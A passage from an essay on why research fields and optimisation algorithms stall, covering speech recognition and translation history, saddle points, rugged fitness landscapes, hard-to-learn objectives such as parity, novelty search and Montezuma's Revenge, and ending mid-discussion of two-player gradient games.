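In four of the six cases, the new method at first did worse than the old one on at least one important measure. The two exceptions changed only part of an existing system. Phrase-based translation still used IBM's word matching to find its phrases. The deep networks of 2011 kept the hidden Markov model and its pronunciation dictionary, and were trained on labels that the old Gaussian system had produced. The larger drops in performance came when researchers replaced most of a system at once.

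Only a few groups in speech recognition and machine translation had to accept lower scores while they developed new methods, and they usually had an employer or funder that could wait. Systran went on translating while IBM worked on Candide, and Google ran phrase-based translation until the neural version was better. A field is therefore less likely than a single researcher to get stuck on a plateau, provided that somebody funds the groups that are behind.

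These six methods all eventually outperformed their rivals. Researchers tried many others that started out worse and stayed worse, so poor early results are no reason to expect a method to improve later.

### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that this history fits a general pattern. Researchers keep building their own knowledge into their systems, which is satisfying and helps at first, but later leads to a plateau and can even hinder progress. He sees the breakthrough eventually coming from search or learning, which can use the growing supply of computing power. He calls the lesson bitter because the methods that succeed rely so little on what the researchers knew about the problem.

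Systran's hand-written rules still made it the most accurate machine translation system in 1993. But statistical systems improved with more text and faster computers, and neural networks later eliminated most of the parts that statisticians had designed by hand.

In speech recognition, statistical methods clearly beat hand-built knowledge in the 1980s, though Sutton says they had already done so in a DARPA competition in the 1970s. The most successful system in that DARPA programme, Carnegie Mellon's Harpy, understood about 95 per cent of test sentences with a vocabulary of 1,011 words. Harpy combined the two approaches. It borrowed its search through a network of states from Baker's statistical system, but it dropped the probabilities of moving between states, and people had written much of the knowledge in the network.

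The plateau of the 2000s is a bigger difficulty, because the method that stopped improving already learned from data. More data did help it. An older-style system trained on about 2,000 hours of speech, with extra processing to adapt to each speaker, got 18.6 per cent of the words wrong on a test where the deep network, trained on 309 hours, got 18.5 per cent wrong. A better learning method ended the plateau, and it needed more computing power but less than a sixth of the data.

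The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton a week later in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that learning systems still need human ingenuity, but that it moves to designing networks and preparing training data. Image-recognition networks, for example, work well partly because people built in the idea that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. He also objected that most universities couldn't afford the computing and that chips were improving more slowly.

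Both records support Brooks on the first point. IBM's program learned from the work of parliamentary translators, and attention was a human idea that made a large difference. But the kind of knowledge people supplied changed. A rule about Russian endings doesn't help with Arabic, while attention works for both languages and for speech. Sutton's advice is most convincing as a preference for ideas that apply widely and improve with more computing power.

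According to Bar-Hillel, Warren Weaver suggested in 1949 that a machine could work out a word's meaning from enough of the words around it. IBM's small experiment of 1990 used 1,000 English and 1,700 French words, which makes 1.7 million possible pairs, each with its own probability. The computer in the 1954 demonstration could store only 8,192 numbers on its drum. This history doesn't tell a researcher when to switch methods.

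## Do more dimensions remove the traps?

New methods in speech recognition and machine translation often did worse at first than the ones they replaced. If Ronald Fisher was right that true peaks are very rare in many dimensions, researchers with enough things to vary should nearly always have a route without such losses. Physicists, biologists and computer scientists have tested this idea on landscapes they can describe exactly. It holds for some and fails badly for others, depending on how the dimensions interact and whether the search has a gradient to follow.

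### Going round a valley

A third component, C, got the researcher out of the two-choice trap, but only because it interacted with A. The table compares that C with one that has a separate effect:

| Design | C has a separate effect | C changes the effect of A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 |
| C | 61 | 61 |
| A and C | 56 | 64 |
| B and C | 56 | 56 |
| A, B and C | 81 | 82 |

If C has a separate effect, the researcher adds it and gets stuck at 61, because adding either A or B still loses 5 points. If C changes the effect of A, the researcher can keep improving by adding C, then A, then B.

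*The geometry of evolution* (Conrad, 1990) calls this kind of route an extradimensional bypass. Conrad studied how a species gets from one peak to another. If a given mutation has a 1 in 10¹⁰ chance of occurring, a change that needs two mutations at once takes about 10¹⁰ times as long as one that can happen one mutation at a time. Evolution therefore depends on stepwise routes, and Conrad thought it a reasonable intuition that more dimensions make such routes more likely.

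Conrad also saw a drawback to adding dimensions, because an organism has to be stable to survive and the ecologist Robert May had shown that large random systems tend to be unstable. If a system has m components, a share C of the possible pairs interact, and the average strength of an interaction is s, the system almost certainly becomes unstable when s√(mC) exceeds 1. With a tenth of the pairs interacting, s can be at most about 0.32 for 100 components and about 0.03 for 10,000. Conrad concluded that organisms evolve best if they have spare parts and many weak interactions. He put computer programs at the other extreme, because a blind change to one instruction usually breaks the whole program.

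In *Making Evolution an Offer It Can't Refuse*, Bongard and Paul (2001) evolved a simulated two-legged robot. Searching over both its controller and the distribution of its mass produced better walking than searching over the controller alone, even though the space was larger. Letting the search vary a different set of body measurements made no significant difference. Like the version of C with a separate effect, those extra dimensions apparently didn't provide a way around the traps.

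### How often a bypass exists

In *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths*, Wu, Dai and colleagues (2016) counted bypasses in a real molecule, a bacterial protein that binds to antibodies. They varied four positions in the protein, each of which can hold any of 20 amino acids, giving 20⁴ = 160,000 variants. They measured how well the variants folded and bound, then sampled about 20,000 cases of the two-choice trap from the results.

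In more than 40 per cent of these cases, the protein could get round the trap by temporarily using a different amino acid at one of the two positions. In fewer than 20 per cent, it could get round the trap through another position, the equivalent of component C. On average, 0.27 of the 38 candidate routes of that kind worked for each trap, or about 0.7 per cent.

The whole protein has 56 positions, which would give 1,026 candidates for each trap. At the same success rate, about seven of them would work. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because Wu and colleagues deliberately chose four positions that interact unusually strongly.

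A search that escapes one trap may still not reach the best design. *Novelty Search Promotes Antigenic Diversity in Microbial Pathogens* reports that, in the same protein landscape, the highest peak's basin of attraction covers only 0.36 per cent of the landscape. In simulations, a search that considered only fitness found this peak just a few times, when it happened to start nearby.

Another experiment, published in 2023 by Andrei Papkou and colleagues, was more encouraging. The researchers studied a bacterial gene for an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim attacks. They measured how well bacteria grew in the drug with each of more than 260,000 versions of the gene, covering nearly every combination of letters at nine positions in its DNA. They found 514 peaks, but many steadily rising paths led to the highest ones, so a landscape can have hundreds of traps and still be fairly easy to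 climb.

Steps that leave fitness unchanged also help. In 2022 Sam Greenbury, Ard Louis and Sebastian Ahnert studied computer models of how RNA and proteins fold, and gave each folded shape a random fitness. A population could still get from almost any shape to the fittest one without losing fitness on the way, because many different sequences fold into the same shape. The population can drift among these sequences until it reaches one that is a single step from a fitter shape.

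Metabolism has a similar structure. In *High-Dimensional Adaptive Landscapes Facilitate Evolutionary Innovation*, Wagner treats each of about 5,000 known chemical reactions as present or absent, which gives 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible metabolisms. He and his colleagues changed simulated metabolisms one reaction at a time and kept only the changes that left them able to live on the same foods. Some of the resulting metabolisms shared fewer than 25 per cent of their reactions but had the same abilities. The metabolisms one reaction away from them had quite different new abilities, so a long series of neutral changes could make it possible to live on new foods.

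These results are good evidence that biological landscapes have more ways around traps than the picture of hills and valleys suggests. But a population of a billion bacteria can try sideways steps, which neither help nor hurt, using almost none of its resources. A research group needs as much time and money to test a change that makes no difference as to test one that helps.

### Flat points in a smooth landscape

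A training algorithm that follows the gradient can stop only where the slope is zero in every direction. The way the surface curves around such a point determines whether it is a minimum. In D dimensions there are D separate curvatures, and if none is zero, the point is a minimum only when all of them are positive, meaning the surface curves upward.

If a fair coin flip decided whether the surface at a flat point curved up or down in each of D dimensions, the point would be a minimum with probability 2⁻ᴰ. That is 1 in 4 for two dimensions, 1 in 1,024 for ten and about 1 in 10³⁰ for a hundred. In many dimensions, nearly all the other flat points would be saddle points.

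Unlike coin flips, the curvatures at a real flat point are not independent of one another. Bray and Dean (2006), in *The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces*, did a more careful calculation for a type of random landscape called a Gaussian field. In their version, the relationship between the heights of two points depends only on the distance between them. They found that in many dimensions, a flat point's height largely determines its shape. High flat points have many downward directions, lower ones have fewer, and below a certain height almost all flat points are minima. Across all heights, their formulas imply that about e⁻ᴺ of the flat points in N dimensions are minima, where e is roughly 2.72.

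If the error of a neural network behaved like this, an algorithm that stopped at a high error would almost certainly be near a saddle and could still go down. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, tested this prediction on a small network with one hidden layer. They trained it on shrunken versions of two standard image sets, searched for flat points and measured the curvatures at each. As predicted, the flat points with higher errors had a larger share of downward directions. The curvatures did not follow the random-landscape formula exactly. Many were close to zero, so the flat points were surrounded by a plateau, where slow progress could easily be mistaken for a local minimum.

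Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, tried to explain why a network's loss surface should resemble a random landscape. They wrote the network's output as a sum over all the paths from its inputs to its output. A network with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and one output has a million such paths. Each path contributes its input multiplied by the three weights along it, if all its units are active.

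To make the sum manageable, they treated the inputs on the million paths as independent random numbers, although there are only 100 different inputs. They also assumed that each path is active at random with the same probability, that most weights are redundant, and that the rest are spread evenly over the paths. Finally, they fixed the total size of the weights. Under these assumptions, the network's error has the same form as the energy of a spin glass, a physicist's model of a disordered magnet. Mathematicians had already worked out the landscape of that model. Its lowest flat points lie in a band just above the global minimum, and the number of local minima outside the band shrinks exponentially as the network grows.

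Choromanska and colleagues described their own assumptions as "possibly unrealistic". Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020), in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, called those assumptions very strong and extended the analysis beyond rectified linear units to test how far it holds. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), more recent researchers have mostly stopped trying to derive a spin glass from a network and instead use spin-glass landscapes to study how gradient descent behaves.

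The practical evidence is stronger than the derivation. Choromanska and colleagues recall that the small networks of the late 1980s and early 1990s trained unreliably, which helped push people towards methods with a simple bowl-shaped landscape. Researchers later trained large networks several times from different starting points and got nearly the same performance each time, so the bad minima seem to have been a problem of small networks.

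Spare weights probably do more to remove the traps than extra dimensions in general. In 2018 Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir studied networks with 6 to 20 hidden units that had to imitate another network of the same size. They gave a computer-assisted proof that these networks can have bad local minima however many inputs they receive. Making the learning network slightly bigger than the one it was imitating removed most of the problem.

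### Rare in proportion, but numerous

Local optima can be a tiny share of a landscape's flat points and still be numerous. Bray and Dean's landscape fills an N-dimensional box. If the box's sides are shorter than a critical length, it almost certainly contains no minima. If they are twice that length, Bray and Dean's formula gives about 2ᴺ minima. In 100 dimensions, that is about 10³⁰, though only one flat point in 10⁴³ is a minimum.

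Azaïs and Delmas (2025), in *Landscape k-complexity of isotropic centered Gaussian fields*, proved that the expected number of flat points in random landscapes of this sort depends on how fast the searched volume grows as dimensions are added. If the volume grows slowly enough, that number falls exponentially with the number of dimensions. If it grows faster, the number of flat points below a given height can rise exponentially instead. Adding design choices makes a space grow quickly, because each new yes-or-no choice doubles the number of possible designs.

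Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist, invented a model that shows how interactions between parts affect the number of traps. In his NK model, a design has N yes-or-no parts, and each part's contribution depends on its own state and the states of K other parts. The model assigns a random contribution between 0 and 1 to every combination of those states, and the design's score is the average contribution. If K is 0, the parts are independent and there is one peak. If K is N − 1, changing any part changes every contribution, so a design's score is unrelated to the scores of its neighbours.

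In that fully rugged case, each design has N neighbours and is a local optimum if it has the best score in that group of N + 1 designs. The chance of this is 1/(N + 1). Since there are 2ᴺ designs, the expected number of local optima is 2ᴺ/(N + 1).

| Parts (N) | Chance that a design is a local optimum | Expected number of local optima |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 11 | 93 |
| 20 | 1 in 21 | about 50,000 |
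| 100 | 1 in 101 | about 10²⁸ |

The chance that a design beats all N of its neighbours falls far more slowly than 2⁻ᴺ because the N comparisons are not independent. They all involve the same design, and a design that beats its first ten neighbours is probably good, so it is likely to beat the eleventh. A searcher who keeps only improvements soon reaches such a design, because each improvement roughly halves the share of designs that are better still. With 20 parts, the searcher is likely to be stuck after four or five improvements, and with 100 parts after about seven.

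The traps also get worse. As N grows, each score averages more random contributions, so the scores cluster around 0.5. A typical local optimum scores about 0.64 with 10 parts, 0.57 with 100 and 0.53 with 1,000. Kauffman called this the complexity catastrophe.

Most real designs have far fewer interactions, but a few are enough to create many traps. Suppose a system has 20 choices that form ten separate copies of the two-choice trap, so that each choice interacts with only one other. Each pair is stable with both components or with neither, so the system has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 local optima. A researcher who starts from a random design and makes improvements in a random order gets each pair right half the time, so the chance of getting all ten right is 1 in 1,024. But the researcher usually gets about five right, and so improves the design a good deal before getting stuck.

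### A full timetable

The coin-toss argument assumes that each dimension offers an independent chance to escape. In 2025, the data scientist John Mount used train schedules to argue that constraints are often correlated, so one cause can block many directions at once.

Suppose 100 trains use the same single-track tunnel, and each variable is the time one train enters it. Trains must enter at least five minutes apart. The first can't enter before 6:00 and the last can't enter after 14:15, which leaves exactly enough time for 99 gaps of five minutes.

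Each train could go a minute earlier or a minute later, so the planner has 200 small changes to try. All of them fail, because moving any one train by a minute brings it too close to another or takes it outside the permitted hours. If each change had an independent 50 per cent chance of being allowed, the chance of all 200 failing would be about 1 in 10⁶⁰. Moving several trains by a few minutes doesn't work either, because the timetable has no slack anywhere.

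This is true whatever order the trains run in, and 100 trains can run in about 10¹⁵⁸ orders. Suppose the planner wants as many passengers as possible to travel early. A timetable that sends 99 nearly empty trains ahead of a full one is still a local optimum, as is the best timetable. Adding one train and five more minutes would give the planner one more variable and 101 times as many traps.

The traps disappear if the planner can use a different kind of step, swapping two neighbouring trains. Every swap that moves a fuller train forward is then an improvement, and the planner reaches the best order after at most 4,950 swaps. Understanding what blocks the small changes helps more here than adding another hundred things to vary.

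### How long an escape takes

Even when a way out exists, finding it may take a long time. The function 5x² − y², an example in the paper by Dauphin and colleagues, has a saddle where x and y are both zero, and the ways down lead along y. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 multiplies y by 1.2 at each step, so y reaches 1 after 38 steps if it starts at 0.001 and after 114 if it starts at one billionth. If y starts at exactly zero, the algorithm goes to the saddle and stays there.

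Newton's method, a standard way to speed up a search, makes this worse. It divides the slope in each direction by the curvature, which allows large steps where the ground is nearly flat. But downward curvature is negative, so dividing by it reverses the step. On 5x² − y², the method jumps to the saddle in one step from any starting point. Dauphin and colleagues proposed ignoring the minus sign when dividing, and found that their version did better than the usual methods on several deep and recurrent networks.

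One saddle delays gradient descent only briefly unless it starts very close to the ridge, but a chain of saddles can delay it much longer. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) constructs well-behaved functions on which plain gradient descent takes exponential time, even from fairly natural random starting points. While the algorithm slowly leaves one saddle, it drifts closer to the ridge of the next, so each escape takes longer than the one before. If the first escape takes 38 steps and each takes twice as long as the last, the tenth takes about 19,000 steps and the fortieth about 20 trillion. *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time* (Zuo, 2020) shows that a function of two variables can cause an exponential delay.

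Small random pushes solve this problem. If a push moves the algorithm 0.001 away from the ridge at each saddle, each escape takes about 38 steps, and forty escapes take about 1,500. In *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017) proved that the number of steps gradient descent needs with such pushes grows only as a power of the logarithm of the dimension. A million-fold increase in weights, from a thousand to a billion, triples the logarithm, so even its fourth power grows only 81-fold.

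In practice, researchers estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples, which adds noise. *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) extends the result to these noisy gradients with added pushes. The number of steps still depends only weakly on the number of weights if each batch's gradient changes smoothly with the weights. Without that condition, the guaranteed upper limit on steps grows in proportion to the number of weights.

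These guarantees hold only if each saddle has a definite downward direction, and even then training may reach only a local minimum. Choromanska and colleagues proved that finding the global minimum gets harder as their model network grows. They considered this unimportant because the global minimum often fits the training examples too closely and does worse on new ones. The theory therefore helps explain why training usually finds good weights, without showing that they are the best.

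Searches in discrete steps have no such general remedy. In 2019 Artem Kaznatcheev, who applies computer science to evolution, proved that even a landscape with a single peak can have rising paths of exponential length. A population that keeps one beneficial mutation at a time could go on improving and still not reach the top in any realistic time. If a widely believed conjecture about computation is true, there are also landscapes with several peaks where no evolutionary process can find even a local optimum quickly.

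A research field on such a landscape could always find another improvement and still might never get near the best design. But Kaznatcheev's results, like the NP-completeness theorems, are about worst cases, and nobody has shown that AI designs form a landscape of this kind.

### Searching without a gradient

Fisher also described a landscape that has no traps but still becomes harder to climb as dimensions are added. In his 1930 geometric model, an organism has n traits, with one best combination, and is at a distance z from that optimum. A mutation moves the organism a distance r in a random direction, and is an improvement if the organism ends up closer to the optimum.

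Let c be the fraction of the step that points straight at the optimum, from −1 to 1. By ordinary geometry, the square of the new distance is z² − 2zrc + r². This is smaller than z² only if c is greater than r/2z. In many dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to the one that leads to the optimum, so c is usually close to zero. Its values roughly follow a bell curve with a spread of 1/√n. The chance of an improvement is therefore about

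1 − Φ(r√n/2z),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a random number from the standard bell curve (with an average of 0 and a spread of 1) is less than x.

If each step is a tenth of the distance to the optimum, the chance falls like this:

| Traits (n) | r√n/2z | Chance of an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 3 in 10 million |

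Smaller steps are more likely to help. With 10,000 traits, cutting the step to a hundredth of the distance raises the chance to 0.31, but each success then gains much less. With the best possible step size, a searcher who tries random changes and keeps the improvements needs about 3.4 trials per trait to halve the distance, or 340 trials for 100 traits and 34,000 for 10,000. At one trial a day, the first search would take about a year and the second more than 90 years.

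A training algorithm avoids this problem because it can calculate the gradient. Researchers can't do that with ideas, so results about saddles don't carry over well from weights to research. People also disagree about whether AI designs change continuously enough to have slopes. But researchers don't choose at random either. If they know which 100 of a design's 10,000 dimensions contain everything wrong with it, they can change only those. The chance that a random step helps, if its length is a tenth of the distance to the best design, then rises from 3 in 10 million to 31 in 100. Understanding the problem can therefore make up for much of the lack of a gradient.

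In Fisher's model, the score always shows whether the organism has moved closer. On a plateau, even this information is missing.

### Interdependent parts in technology

A 2011 model by McNerney, Farmer, Redner and Trancik applies similar reasoning to technology. In the model, a technology has many components, each with a cost. An engineer picks a component at random and redesigns it together with the d − 1 others it affects. Each redesigned component gets a random new cost, and the engineer keeps the new versions only if their total cost is lower than that of the old ones.

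In the simplest case, each new cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum. If d is 1, halving the cost of a component halves the chance that the next attempt will beat it. If d is 3, three new costs have to be low together, so halving the current costs makes success one-eighth as likely. In general, the chance falls by a factor of 2ᵈ. Over the long run, the total number of attempts must grow by a factor of 2ᵈ to halve the technology's cost.

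| Components that change together (d) | Total attempts needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times as many |
| 3 | 8 times as many |
| 10 | 1,024 times as many |

The long-run rate of improvement therefore depends more on how many components have to change together than on how many there are in total. This is a problem for the argument that a field with a thousand things to try will hardly ever be stuck, which relied on each change having a fixed 1 per cent chance of helping. Suppose instead that changes come in groups of three and the costs have already been halved three times. An attempt's chance of success has then fallen by a factor of 8³ = 512, to about 0.002 per cent, and there is a 98 per cent chance that a thousand attempts will all fail.

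Progress can also become uneven. If one component affects many more parts than the rest, it becomes a bottleneck. The other components keep improving until that one accounts for most of the remaining cost. The technology then hardly improves for a long time, until a successful redesign of that component and the parts it affects produces a large gain. In the model, this happens without any loss of interest or funding.

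The model fits the way the costs of many technologies have fallen, but so do other explanations. The model also assumes that engineers learn nothing from failed attempts. An engineer who works out why three parts clash can do much better than chance, or redesign the connections between them so that each part can change separately.

Patents offer a more direct test. In 2001 Lee Fleming and Olav Sorenson used Kauffman's model to study about 17,000 US patents granted in May and June 1990. They treated each invention as a combination of existing technologies. To estimate how interdependent those technologies were, they looked at how readily inventors had combined them with others in the past. They measured an invention's usefulness by how often later patents cited it.

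Patents whose parts were moderately interdependent received the most citations. Highly interdependent combinations received fewer, which is consistent with the complexity catastrophe. Some interdependence seems to be useful because parts that affect each other can do things together that separate parts cannot, like A and B in the two-choice trap. But citations measure how much other inventors use an idea, which isn't the same as how well it works. The data also leave out attempts that never led to a patent. If inventors fail more often with highly interdependent parts, the true disadvantage of high interdependence is larger than it appears from citations.

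## Why are some objective functions harder to optimise than others?

Gradient descent can adjust billions of weights until a network translates Chinese, but it can fail completely at a puzzle with 30 on-off inputs, so the number of dimensions can't be the main source of difficulty. An objective function may be hard for a given search method because it is nearly flat, rewards steps in the wrong direction, rewards only complete success, or changes during the search. Some of AI's stalls ended when researchers kept their goal but changed the objective function they used to pursue it.

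### The mesa phenomenon

*Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Minsky, 1961) praised hill climbing because it scales well with the number of parameters. Measuring the slope takes about the same work for each parameter, so doubling the parameters only doubles the work. Minsky thought that the usual trouble on really difficult problems was finding any significant peak at all, rather than the false peaks that many people supposed were the method's main weakness. On such problems, a small change in a parameter tends to make either no difference or a large one, so the landscape consists mostly of flat regions, or mesas, which Minsky called the mesa phenomenon.

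A three-digit combination lock is an extreme example of an objective that is hard to optimise. Someone with two digits right gets the same result as someone with none right, so a failed attempt doesn't show how close it was.

Hidden parity is a similar puzzle for a neural network. Someone secretly picks some of d on-off inputs, and the right answer depends on whether an odd or even number of the picked inputs are on. (With two inputs, both picked, this is exclusive-or.) Suppose the secret set has ten inputs and a model uses only nine of them. Its answer is wrong whenever the tenth is on, which is half the time, so it scores 50 per cent, the same as a coin toss. Any two different sets give the same answer in exactly half of all cases, so every wrong guess gets this score, however close it is to the secret set.

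In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained a network with one hidden layer on this puzzle. The layer had ten units for each input, more than enough to represent any parity. Accuracy fell as they added inputs, and at around 30 the network did no better than chance after a reasonable amount of training. The problem was the gradient, which was almost the same whichever inputs mattered. They ruled out local minima and saddle points as the likely cause. They proved that the gradient's variance across secret sets is at most a quantity that depends on the network, divided by the number of possible sets. For 30 inputs there are 2³⁰ sets, or about a billion.

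This is strong evidence that gradient descent can't learn large random parities, but *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that it isn't a proof. The right algorithm can work out the parity from the gradients on individual examples. The puzzle can also be solved easily without gradients. Each example gives one equation about which inputs matter, and a computer can solve a few dozen such equations almost instantly if none of the answers are wrong.

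### Hidden progress

If only a few inputs matter, the gradient contains a weak signal about which ones. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained many kinds of network on parities of two, three or four inputs out of as many as 30. The error usually stayed near 50 per cent for a long time, then dropped rapidly to zero.

The networks probably didn't find the answer by random search. A random search sometimes succeeds very early, but none of the researchers' million trials did. How long a network took also depended much more on its starting weights than on which examples it saw.

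Barak and colleagues explain the clue with a single unit whose weights all start at 1. For 51 inputs, their formulas give the following slopes:

| Inputs that matter | Slope for each of them | Slope for each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.00007 |

The algorithm therefore changes the right weights more than the wrong ones from the first step, if it can measure the slopes accurately. But the noise in its estimates shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples. The slope for a relevant input is 49 times smaller when four inputs matter than when two do, so detecting it takes about 2,400 (49²) times as many examples.

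As training continues, the right weights gradually grow, but the error hardly changes until they are large. Barak and colleagues proved that, for an idealised network with many inputs, the error is at least 49 per cent for nearly all of training. They could track progress by measuring how far the weights had moved from their starting values. The error alone would look as flat as it does in the hopeless case of a large random parity.

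### The information exponent

*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) introduces a way to calculate how long some plateaus last. In one of its main examples, each input is a list of d random numbers, and the answer is f(x), where x is a weighted sum of those numbers and f is a known function. The learner has to find the weights.

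Let m be the overlap between the learner's weights and the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. A random guess in d dimensions has an overlap of about 1/√d, which is 0.03 for d = 1,000. Near m = 0, the average error falls in proportion to mᵏ, where k is called the information exponent. A higher k means a flatter start. The slope there doesn't depend on m if k is 1, but if k is 4 it is proportional to m³, which is only about 0.00003 for the random guess above.

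Ben Arous and colleagues proved how much data the learner needs to leave the plateau if it uses each example once. Ignoring constant factors and some logarithms, the numbers for d = 1,000 are:

| Information exponent (k) | Growth with d | Examples for d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | d | 1,000 |
| 2 | d log d | 7,000 |
| 3 | d² | 1 million |
| 4 | d³ | 1 billion |

For k of 3 or more, the general formula is dᵏ⁻¹. *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD* (Damian, Nichani and colleagues, 2023) gives a rough derivation. With the best step size, one example raises the overlap by a fraction of about m²ᵏ⁻⁴/d. At the start m² is 1/d, so this fraction is 1/dᵏ⁻¹. For k = 4 and d = 1,000, each example at first raises the overlap by about one part in a billion.

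Once the learner leaves the plateau, it needs only about d more examples, so when k is 2 or more, it uses nearly all the data to get off the plateau. In one simulation with d = 3,000, Ben Arous and colleagues used 90 million examples for a function with k = 3. When they started the learner at an overlap of 0.5, 1.5 million were plenty.

A small change to an objective can make it much harder to optimise. The function x³ has an exponent of 1 because x³ tends to rise with x, so the answers are correlated with the right weighted sum. Subtracting 3x removes that correlation and raises the exponent to 3, although x³ − 3x looks no more complicated.

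Damian and colleagues later shortened these plateaus by averaging the loss over a wide area around the current weights, which strengthens the signal at the start. This cuts the number of examples needed to about dᵏᐟ², or a million for k = 4 and d = 1,000.

In *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) got further by using the same examples twice. In 5,000 dimensions, with 15,000 examples, their learner found part of the hidden direction for x³ − 3x in two steps. A learner that used fresh examples at each step found nothing. Reusing examples has the same effect as transforming the answers. The answer x³ − 3x is uncorrelated with x, but its cube is correlated with x, so a learner that can use the cube can move toward the hidden direction.

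That trick fails for an even function, where x and −x give the same answer, because no transformation can then be correlated with x. The standard example with k = 4 is even, and no fixed number of steps is enough for it. But according to *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025), with more steps and the right settings, reuse needs only about d examples for any polynomial, apart from logarithmic factors. That would reduce the billion examples to some thousands.

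*Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) proves that standard gradient descent, without these changes, still needs roughly dᵏ⁻¹ steps. Earlier proofs had established this only for a simplified version of the algorithm. The length of a plateau therefore depends on both the objective and how the learner uses its data.

### Deceptive objectives

A deceptive objective has a clear slope that leads the wrong way. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) compares it to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when people try to pull their fingers out. To escape, they first have to push their fingers further in.

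Lehman and Stanley evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. In the standard version, the networks whose robots finished closest to the goal produced the next generation. The hard maze had dead ends close to the goal, and the correct route led away from the goal at first. Robots got stuck in the dead ends because any small change that led them back out lowered their scores.

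In novelty search, a network scored well if its robot finished far from where earlier robots had finished. The program used the goal only to check whether a robot had reached it. As a control, the researchers also gave the networks random scores.

| Maze | Closeness to goal | Random scores | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 21 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
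| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | Not tested | 5 of 100 |

On the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than giving robots random scores. Novelty search worked because a dead end stops being new after a few robots have finished there. After that, robots can only finish somewhere new by learning to get through more of the maze.

Removing two of the maze's outer walls made novelty search fail, because a robot could always finish somewhere new by wandering off across the empty space outside, without learning anything about the maze. The size of the space of possible behaviours doesn't explain the failure by itself, because novelty search did about as well as before in the enclosed maze when Lehman and Stanley described each robot by 200 points along its path instead of just its final position. Novelty search does badly when there are endless easy ways to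 be different that have nothing to do with the goal.

Novelty search also needs someone to decide which differences count. Final position is a good choice for a maze, and the researchers knew that in advance. Scoring by the remaining distance along the corridors would also have removed the deception, because every step on the right route would have improved the score. But calculating that distance requires a map of the maze, and in most research nobody has the equivalent of that map.

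*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that the more ambitious an objective is, the less information its gradient gives. Lehman and Stanley designed the hard maze in their experiment to be deceptive, so their results are better evidence that deceptive objectives exist than that ambitious objectives are usually deceptive.

### Montezuma's Revenge

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores an underground temple. The score stays at zero until the player gets a key, and reaching it requires climbing down ladders, jumping to a rope and avoiding a skull. The player loses a life after a fall or a collision on the way.

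A reinforcement learning program learns by trial and error from rewards, so it can't learn from the score until it gets some points by accident. The Atari joystick and button allow 18 actions. If reaching the key that earns the first points in Montezuma's Revenge took just 12 correct choices in a row, random play would succeed about once in 10¹⁵ tries. In 2015 DeepMind published results for DQN, a program it had trained separately on each of 49 Atari games. DQN beat a professional human tester at many of them, but on Montezuma's Revenge it scored 0 to the tester's 4,367.

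Researchers then added rewards for exploration. In 2016 a DeepMind group gave its program a bonus for seeing unfamiliar screens. The program explored 15 of the first level's 24 rooms, compared with two without the bonus. In 2018 a similar method from OpenAI averaged about 8,000 points and sometimes finished the level.

Another OpenAI program learned from a single recording of a person playing. It started near the end of the recording, where only a few correct moves led to points, and practised from there until it succeeded. Then it moved its starting point back a little and practised again. In the example with 12 choices, this replaces 10¹⁵ tries with about 18 tries at each of 12 stages, or about 216 in all. The program reached 74,500 points.

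Lehman and Stanley were part of the team at Uber that largely solved the game. Their program, Go-Explore, kept a list of places it had reached, returned to one of them and explored from there. It averaged more than 43,000 points without special knowledge of the game, and more than 650,000 when the researchers gave it information such as the room number and the keys collected. Early versions returned to a place by loading a saved copy of the game, but a robot in a real building can't reload an earlier state.

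These groups kept the game and its scoring the same, but changed what their programs got rewards for or where the programs started. This helped because the hard part was getting the first points.

### Targets that move

The landscape stays fixed in all these examples. In some kinds of training, though, two models learn at once and each model's objective depends on the other's behaviour, so the landscape changes as they learn.

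The simplest case is a game with two numbers, x and y. One player changes x to make the product xy as small as possible, and the other changes y to make it as large as possible. The balance point is x = 0, y = 0, where neither player can gain by moving alone. The slope for x is y and the slope for y is x, so with step size η, both players move at the same time like this:

x becomes x − ηy, and y becomes y + ηx.

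The squared distance from the balance point is x² + y². After one step it is (x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)², which simplifies to (1 + η²)(x² + y²). The distance therefore grows at every step, and the players spiral outwards. With a step size of 0.1, it grows by half a per cent per step and doubles after about 140 steps. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it.

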